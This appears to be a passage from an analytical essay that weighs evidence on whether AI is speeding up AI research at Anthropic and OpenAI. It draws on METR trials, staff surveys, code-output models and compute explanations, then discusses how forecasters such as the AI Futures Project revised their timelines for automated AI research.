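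This is good evidence that the industry as a whole didn't double its pace again before June. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which started behind and restricted access to its best model in the spring. A speedup at one company raises the industry's best score only once that company takes the lead.

The timing is a slight problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a reasoning mode, in February 2025, eight months before the break. On that explanation, the cause would have to be a later increase in the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its first use.

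METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grows at its usual rate. Raising reinforcement learning's share from 10% to 80% (invented figures) would multiply it by eight, which a company couldn't do twice. dprkay suspects that the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, this source of extra progress should soon run out.

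Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't lower pretraining loss. If Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026, reinforcement learning can't fully explain the acceleration. But something other than AI could have caused the faster fall, such as a backlog of delayed work like the one gw suspects at OpenAI.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since late 2025, but they may not disagree much about late 2025 itself. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and the stronger models it produced could now be helping to sustain it.

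### More computing power and more people

Even if training compute didn't cause the acceleration, the computing power that researchers use for experiments could have. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

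Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}.$$

Suppose AI triples what researchers get done, and Anthropic triples their computing power on top of its usual growth. Software then improves three times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would have improved 1.83 times as fast, so AI's labour accounts for 41% of the increase (0.83 / 2).

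That percentage depends on the order of the calculation. The extra computing power alone would have made progress 1.64 times as fast. If we credit it first, AI's labour gets the remaining 1.36, or 68% of the increase. No single share is correct when the effects of two causes multiply. But both figures are below METR's 80%, so the argument matters if Anthropic did increase research compute this much. Its incentive to do so doesn't prove that it did, and year-by-year figures for the compute used in its experiments would be much better evidence.

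In a sense, AI also caused the extra compute, since Anthropic would have bought it to keep up with more productive researchers. Separating the two still helps with forecasting. A feedback loop that needs ever more chips is slower, and easier for governments to restrict, than one that runs on a fixed stock. Tadepalli takes the result as a reason to favour regulations that limit research compute.

Hiring is a less likely explanation for a doubling. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities has been growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year. That steady growth helped produce the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it also sped up or brought in unusually good people. With an exponent of 0.55, a company would need about 3.5 times as many researchers as usual to double the pace of software progress, and more to double the overall pace.

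### What happened in randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on work without relying on anyone's opinion. In early 2025 METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, who submitted their own tasks. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

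METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

In February 2026 METR said that these results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

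A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and 18 hours on each of the other three, so it saves 61 hours out of 200, or about 30%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Task times in the trial were also hard to measure, because some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another. METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds.

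Even so, the results are useful for judging late 2025. An 18% saving in time means working 1.2 times as fast, and the favourable end of the interval, 38%, means 1.6 times. If Anthropic's researchers had gained no more than that, AI alone couldn't have doubled the company's pace in 2025. This agrees with METR's view that other factors were important at first. Anthropic's internal models a year later were far more capable than anything these developers had, so the trial can't be used to estimate their effect.

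### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys are cheaper and can cover recent models, but people seem to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about two kinds of gain from AI. The gain in *speed* is how much faster they finish tasks, and the gain in *value* is how much more useful work they produce overall. If AI lets a researcher build an elaborate dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days, the gain in speed is large, but the dashboard may be worth very little.

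The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is for roughly the same period in which METR's first trial found a slowdown, although most of the respondents were not in that trial.

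Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Anthropic's own surveys have been smaller and less careful. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each relied on responses from fewer than 20 people. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative response, a noticeable error in a sample that small. By October the company was informally polling staff on Slack, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR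 treated this as very loose evidence.

Respondents to a poll in March reported a median gain of 4 times in output, and those in October reported an average gain of 12 times in speed. Because the polls used different measures, these figures don't show that uplift tripled in seven months, even if both groups exaggerated equally. In METR's survey, the same people gave much higher answers for speed than for value. If that gap applied at Anthropic, 12 times the speed would correspond to about 6 to 8 times the value.

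### Eight times the code

Company records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used economic models in a July note to estimate what this increase implies for research.

In the simplest model, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce *M* times as much code, their total output rises by

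$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

For people who spend half their time on code, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, assuming AI helps with nothing else.

Researchers might find code a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution, while keeping the code output at eight times its old level:

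| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would write eight times as much code only if writing it had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If it substitutes well, they would spend most of the day on code, so a smaller speedup would be enough to produce the eightfold rise. This is partly luck, because the answer varies least when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

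The estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. If AI helps much less with important code than with routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and lowers the uplift to about 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as code to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa still thought the uplift was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagreed.

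The growth in code also helps with timing. The second column below gives Kwa's figures, and the others come from the simplest model and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The last column assumes that training compute and software used to contribute equally to progress, and that training compute hasn't sped up.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
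|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

On these figures, AI's help with code was too small to explain much of a doubling in late 2025 or in the spring. The rest must have come from AI's help with other work, further gains after June, or causes other than AI. Help with other work is plausible. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive outside coding, the spring uplift would be 3.2, but the overall pace would still be only about 1.45.

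### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' work than Anthropic has. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and agents were succeeding more often at harder tasks. But OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

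A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers inputs such as agent use and outputs such as code and experiments. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that in OpenAI's charts the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, even though researchers' token use had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply.

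A shortage of computing power would explain this pattern. When writing the code for an experiment takes days, faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but only until they are using all the available chips. The September and November reports fit this explanation, since the number of experiments increased and then levelled off.

Researchers could still make faster progress by running better experiments, and the count of experiments doesn't measure their quality. AI might help researchers catch mistakes before a run or combine several ideas in one test. However, choosing good experiments takes research judgement, which agents lacked in the tests with unpublished papers. A tenfold increase in token use probably didn't improve the choice of experiments enough to multiply progress by a similar amount.

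Grendel1209 thinks the data should make people doubt METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI's best models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so similar agents should have brought a similar speedup unless the companies use them very differently. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect at every company with good agents, but a weaker one against an effect specific to Anthropic, which may have more computing power to spare for experiments or researchers whose work is easier to automate. Comparable figures from Anthropic would help a lot, especially since one of its researchers said that AI had led people to try far more ideas.

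The growth in token use also can't continue for long at this rate. dprkay read OpenAI's September chart as showing that the tenth of researchers who used the most tokens each used at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that is nearly $2 million per researcher per working year. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of this, after a few more doublings the tokens would cost more than the researchers.

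### Checking the uplift against the pace

Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall pace. If software is improving two to three times as fast as before, and labour and experiment compute are weighted equally, AI must be multiplying research labour by four to nine. Sustaining the new pace as ideas get harder to find requires a larger multiple, so Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup in the Slack polls.

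Cotra compares this speedup to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, and probably no amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because staff were reporting speed, and the equivalent gain in value could be nearer 6 to 8. Cotra also says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, an uplift of 3 gives an overall pace of about 1.4, 6 gives 1.7, and 12 gives 2.2. The available measures of uplift cover the whole range from 3 to 12.

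The check is more useful for ruling things out. If a good trial found that Anthropic's researchers were only three times as productive with AI, most of a doubling would need another cause. METR's 80% estimate requires AI alone to raise the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which takes an uplift of about 7. Kwa's spring estimate was less than half that, so either uplift rose very quickly over the summer or AI's share is smaller.

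### Short tasks in real work

Naam objects that AI isn't reliable enough at real research work to have such large effects. The 80% time horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google were only about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that people who expect AI to take over its own development soon have relied on tests much tidier than real work.

Agents with a short time horizon can still provide a large uplift, since a researcher can hand over many short tasks. But someone has to give the instructions, check the results and deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes 12 minutes by hand, an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a person spends two minutes on instructions and checking. If the person redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes 4.4 minutes of their time, so they work 2.7 times as fast. Even if instructions and checking took no time, they would work only five times as fast, because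 they would still have to redo the failures.

Researchers could get around this limit by having agents retry and check one another's work, or by giving them smaller tasks they rarely fail. The measured horizon may also understate progress if people give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, these horizons fit an uplift of two or three better than one of ten.

Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, and Naam criticises it for announcing an imminent doubling without them. Anthropic's agents could be much better at its own research than its competitors' agents are at theirs. If they are, Anthropic could easily show it with the same kind of measurement, without revealing any training methods.

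### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has had to judge the cause for itself, because a doubling of progress meets the threshold in its safety policy only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In April, the Mythos Preview system card said the company was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI, and described the gains as mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

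METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

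In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

This announcement is only modest evidence about what caused the past year's acceleration. Anthropic knows far more than outsiders, and meeting the threshold brings extra obligations, so it had some reason to be careful about declaring the threshold met. But the policy lets the company act on a forecast. Anthropic could be right to expect a doubling from its next models even if nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused the last one.

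### Signals to watch

The explanations make different predictions, and the companies already have some of the data needed to test them. *Compute-adjusted efficiency* is the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, compared across models from different dates. It separates gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger training runs. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

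| Signal | AI is speeding up research | Reinforcement learning arrived late | More research compute or staff | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-adjusted efficiency | Improves faster in pretraining and later training, by more than extra compute and staff can explain | Improves faster mainly in later training | Improves faster in proportion to the extra compute and staff | At once, if companies publish it |
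| Timing across laboratories | Companies with similar agents speed up together, including those that sped up in 2024 | Each company speeds up once, when it scales up this training | Each speeds up after buying chips or hiring | About six months |
| Experiments per researcher | Rise, or each experiment brings more progress | Need not change | Rise with the supply of chips | Two or three months, if companies report regularly |
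| Controlled uplift trials | Uplift of about 7 or more at Anthropic | Uplift can be small | Uplift can be small | Three to six months |
| Slope over the next releases | Stays high or steepens as models improve | Stays level, then slows if the share of compute can't rise further | Slows when spending or hiring stops accelerating | Four to ten months |

The trials wouldn't need to be very precise. An uplift of 2 means a task takes half as long, and an uplift of 10 means it takes a tenth as long. Even the interval for the ten returning developers in METR's second trial, about 24 percentage points on either side, would be narrow enough to distinguish the two. Getting people to work without AI is harder. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that the participants don't choose. An AI company could run such trials more easily than an outside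 group, since it already pays its researchers and decides which tools they use.

A change in the slope takes longer to detect because the scores are noisy. Suppose Anthropic releases six leading models a year, each score has a typical error of two points, and the company's pace changes from 29 points a year to either 43 or 15. By the earlier formula, the change would take about four months to detect if the forecaster knew its date and could rule out a jump. With errors of four points and a possible jump, it would take about ten months. A fall to 15 would be strong evidence against AI as the main cause, unless Anthropic had deliberately slowed down. A rise to 43 would be harder to explain by a late start on reinforcement learning, but a large purchase of chips could also cause it, so the forecaster would still need the efficiency figures.

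## Setting a probability on acceleration

A forecaster who takes seriously both the ordinary noise and a possible change of process can combine them in a *mixture*. Let *p* be the probability that a new, faster regime is in force next year. Then

$$P(\text{big year}) = (1-p)\,T + p\,Q,$$

where *T* is the chance of a big year in the old regime and *Q* is its chance in the new one.

The measure in the six-year example usually gains 1 unit a year, and the noise model put the chance of a 2-unit year at 1.4% after allowing for the short record. If the new regime doubles the drift to 2 units, about half of its years will have gains at least that large, so *Q* is 50%. With *p* at 10%, the old regime contributes 1.3 percentage points and the new one contributes 5, which total about 6%. With *p* at 1%, the total is about 2%.

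Here are the totals for three earlier estimates of the tail:

| *p* | Drift and volatility known (*T* = 0.04%) | Twenty-year record (*T* = 0.2%) | Six-year record (*T* = 1.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 16.0% |

The choice of noise model changes the odds 35-fold if *p* is zero, but only by about a quarter if *p* is 10%. Even under the noise model with the largest tail, the new regime accounts for most of the total once *p* passes 2.7%. The government that should refuse a million-dollar precaution when the odds are 0.04% should buy it if *p* is as low as 2%.

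*Q* is uncertain too. If the volatility stayed at 0.3 and the drift rose only to 1.7, a 2-unit year would have about a 16% chance, and with *p* at 10% the total probability would be about 3%. If the drift tripled, nearly every year would be a 2-unit year, and the total would be about 11% with the same *p*.

The six yearly gains help only with *T*, so a forecaster has to get *p* from somewhere else.

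### Where *p* could come from

One way to estimate *p* is to count how often technologies have changed regime before. AI Impacts found robust jumps of a century or more at a rate of about 0.1% a year per trend, but that count leaves out technologies that only doubled their pace. Counting AI companies instead makes *p* 250 times higher. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, which makes two doublings in about eight company-years since the start of 2023, or 25% a year. This figure is probably too high, because people chose these two companies after they had sped up. It also includes doublings that had nothing to do with AI doing research.

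For events that have never happened, forecasters often fall back on Laplace's *rule of succession*. After *s* occurrences in *n* trials, it puts the chance of another at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Six years without a regime change gives a probability of 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Fifty years, roughly the time since Lenat wrote AM, gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. Counting the six years in months raises the chance for the coming year only to 14%, so the answer depends mostly on when the count begins. The rule also treats every trial as equally informative, although no program from the 1970s had a real chance of taking over AI research. And it lowers *p* after every uneventful year, even if AI got better at research that year.

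Experts can take such changes into account, but they disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked two of them how likely it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI better than any human expert. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said about 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data can support a feedback loop over many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole AI research process in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

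Spread evenly over the 25 months before 2029, these forecasts come to about 10% and at least 28% a year. Used as values of *p*, they would put the chance of a 2-unit year at about 6% and 15%. The million-dollar precaution is worth buying under either forecast, but one that costs ten million dollars and averts the same loss is worth it only under Kokotajlo's. Both values of *p* are probably too low for this purpose, since the pace of progress can double without an intelligence explosion.

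Forecasters can also run a feedback model thousands of times with different guesses for its parameters, then use the share of runs in which progress accelerates as *p*. The assumptions are easier to inspect than those behind an expert's judgement, but *p* is only as reliable as the guesses. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, maintains the best-known model of this kind, and its recent forecasts show how much the guesses affect the results.

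### The AI Futures forecasts

The group's model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put this milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

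The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons had continued on their faster recent trend. By August his median was November 2027, while Eli Lifland's was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. If forecasters use their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo's two moves in the same direction are only a hint that he was reacting too slowly.

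The August forecast combined three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they were somewhat encouraged that the methods gave similar dates, and felt somewhat more confident. But the methods used the same model except for how they set the amount of effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, so they could give similar dates and all be wrong about how much AI was already speeding up research.

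A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a current coding uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the extra uplift (the amount above 1). The extra uplift has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here is how the date changes with other inputs that the August post discusses:

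| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's trial) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a probability of less than 4% to a multiplier that high by November.

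If labour and experiment compute are weighted equally, a pace multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 6. The simplified model with Kokotajlo's medians predicts a coding uplift of only 2.5 by mid-November, and the uplift across all research should be lower. With the inputs in the last row of the table, the model predicts a coding uplift of 6.4. So if METR is right, much of the error was in estimating how much AI was already helping in August. The forecasters had the staff survey but reasonably discounted it, because employees probably overestimate their own uplift. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because he deferred to other researchers' impressions.

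If a model gives a 4% probability to each of many events, about one in 25 of them should happen, so one such event doesn't refute the model. It should still lower our confidence in the model somewhat. If a rival model had given the same event 20%, the odds in favour of the rival should rise fivefold, provided the event really happened.

Lifland and his colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. One of their leading explanations is that AI coding is already close to the Automated Coder level. Their earlier scorecards also suggest that the problem lies in the step from capability to research speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.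 But on METR's figures, the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario in November. Either a given level of capability speeds up research more than the group had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

### Forecasts after the miss

In November, Lifland and colleagues focused on a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave AI that could automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

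One of their methods kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, a step known as *conditioning*. These were their median or central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a pace multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
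| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The first method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the extra speed from further automation. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but slower than the growth in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November.

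Conditioning a model on a surprising result can leave only its unusual runs. At most 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs had reached 1.7 in time, so the February date comes from what had been a small fraction of the runs. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's by September. That is hard to reconcile with the tests on unpublished papers, in which agents were bad at choosing ideas and deciding when to abandon them. Anthropic's internal models may be much better than the ones in those tests. If they aren't, the surviving runs may have reached the right speed for the wrong reason, which would make their date for the next milestone unreliable.

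### How other forecasters did

Others besides the AI Futures group had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In August, Lifland and colleagues had cited a private estimate by Greenblatt of a 1.7-fold *labour* uplift. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, that raises the overall pace by only about 1.15 times, so his two estimates agree. It would therefore be misleading to equate Greenblatt's 1.7 with the 1.7 inferred from METR's report.

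Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that automation might start speeding up research substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. If the time horizon kept doubling every 170 days, AI would reach that point in four years. If METR is right, the speedup came about three years sooner, even though the longest 80% horizon METR had reported by May 2026 was about three hours.

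A broader comparison by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by assuming whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

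| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
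| *AI 2027*, yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The misses aren't independent, since one fast trend in AI could produce most of them. How well experts did also depends a lot on which experts answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on a different panel, Todd's forecast of 32% for a date a year later was more optimistic than most.

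Todd's explanation for the early misses is a good argument for using a mixture. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the drift is either 1 or 2 units a year and the volatility is 0.3. The midpoint of 1.5 is then 1.7 volatilities from both, so it is an unlikely result whichever trend is right. Planners get a much better idea of what to prepare for when a forecaster gives each trend its own probability.

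Even so, Todd's table scores forecasts of capability and revenue levels, which gives little evidence of who is good at judging *p*. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still been wrong about whether AI was doing the research.

### Whether one estimate justified the change

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. How far it should move anyone depends on how much more likely METR was to reach its estimate if AI really was multiplying the pace by at least 1.7 than if it wasn't. The table shows the result for two starting probabilities:

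| How many times likelier METR's estimate is if the pace multiplier is at least 1.7 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 4% | 17% | 45% | 81% |
| Starting at 13% | 43% | 75% | 94% |

The 4% in the first row comes from assuming that Kokotajlo's August model was right. A forecaster who saw a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 in that case, would have started at about 13%, roughly three times as high, before seeing any new evidence.

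Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as certain, which no column in the table does. METR's range for the total pace was wide, and the share due to AI is even less certain. On the public evidence, the ratio seems nearer 5 than 100, though someone who has seen the redacted evidence might justify a higher one. The group's final forecasts are less extreme than the February date, so the group did discount the method somewhat.

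The report also wasn't the only evidence. Six weeks earlier, Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He argues that anyone who made a large change in November had probably been mistaken before then. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's report but also relies on AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. This evidence overlaps, though, because METR and Anthropic drew on much of the same internal data.

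Other evidence counts against AI as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers a sevenfold speedup of each researcher, roughly what AI would have to provide to explain most of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, making researchers seven times faster is worth as much as having about 49 times as many, because larger teams duplicate work. If AI provided that speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that.

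OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. From this, Tadepalli calculates a speedup of about 1.3 times per researcher, and an overall pace only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The total effect of AI is larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already providing. The survey also comes from a different company, but forecasters who changed their minds because of METR's interviews and data should give it some weight too. Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks even though many people thought its internal models were too weak to help it compete, which is further evidence against a large effect.

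In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the AI Futures update but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. This seems a more reasonable response to the public evidence than ignoring METR's report or taking its central estimate as settled.

A forecaster also has to decide which beliefs to change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a strong update towards AI soon automating its own research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps:

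| Step | Davidson's reading of the new evidence |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour produces more research effort | Slightly stronger, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | Somewhat stronger, because part of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier |

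A forecaster who doubts that AI caused the speedup should change the third step more and the first less. The second step also has a fairly specific test. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, raising the overall pace to no more than 1.5 times its old level. A true multiplier of 1.7 from labour alone would rule out that version of the bottleneck, but not one that starts to matter at a multiplier of 3.

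Tadepalli adds that METR's report contains no evidence about what happens after AI research is automated. AI that excels at improving AI might still need years of data from other fields to match their best human experts. Two forecasters could therefore agree that *p* for a doubled pace of AI research has risen sharply and still disagree about superintelligence in 2027.
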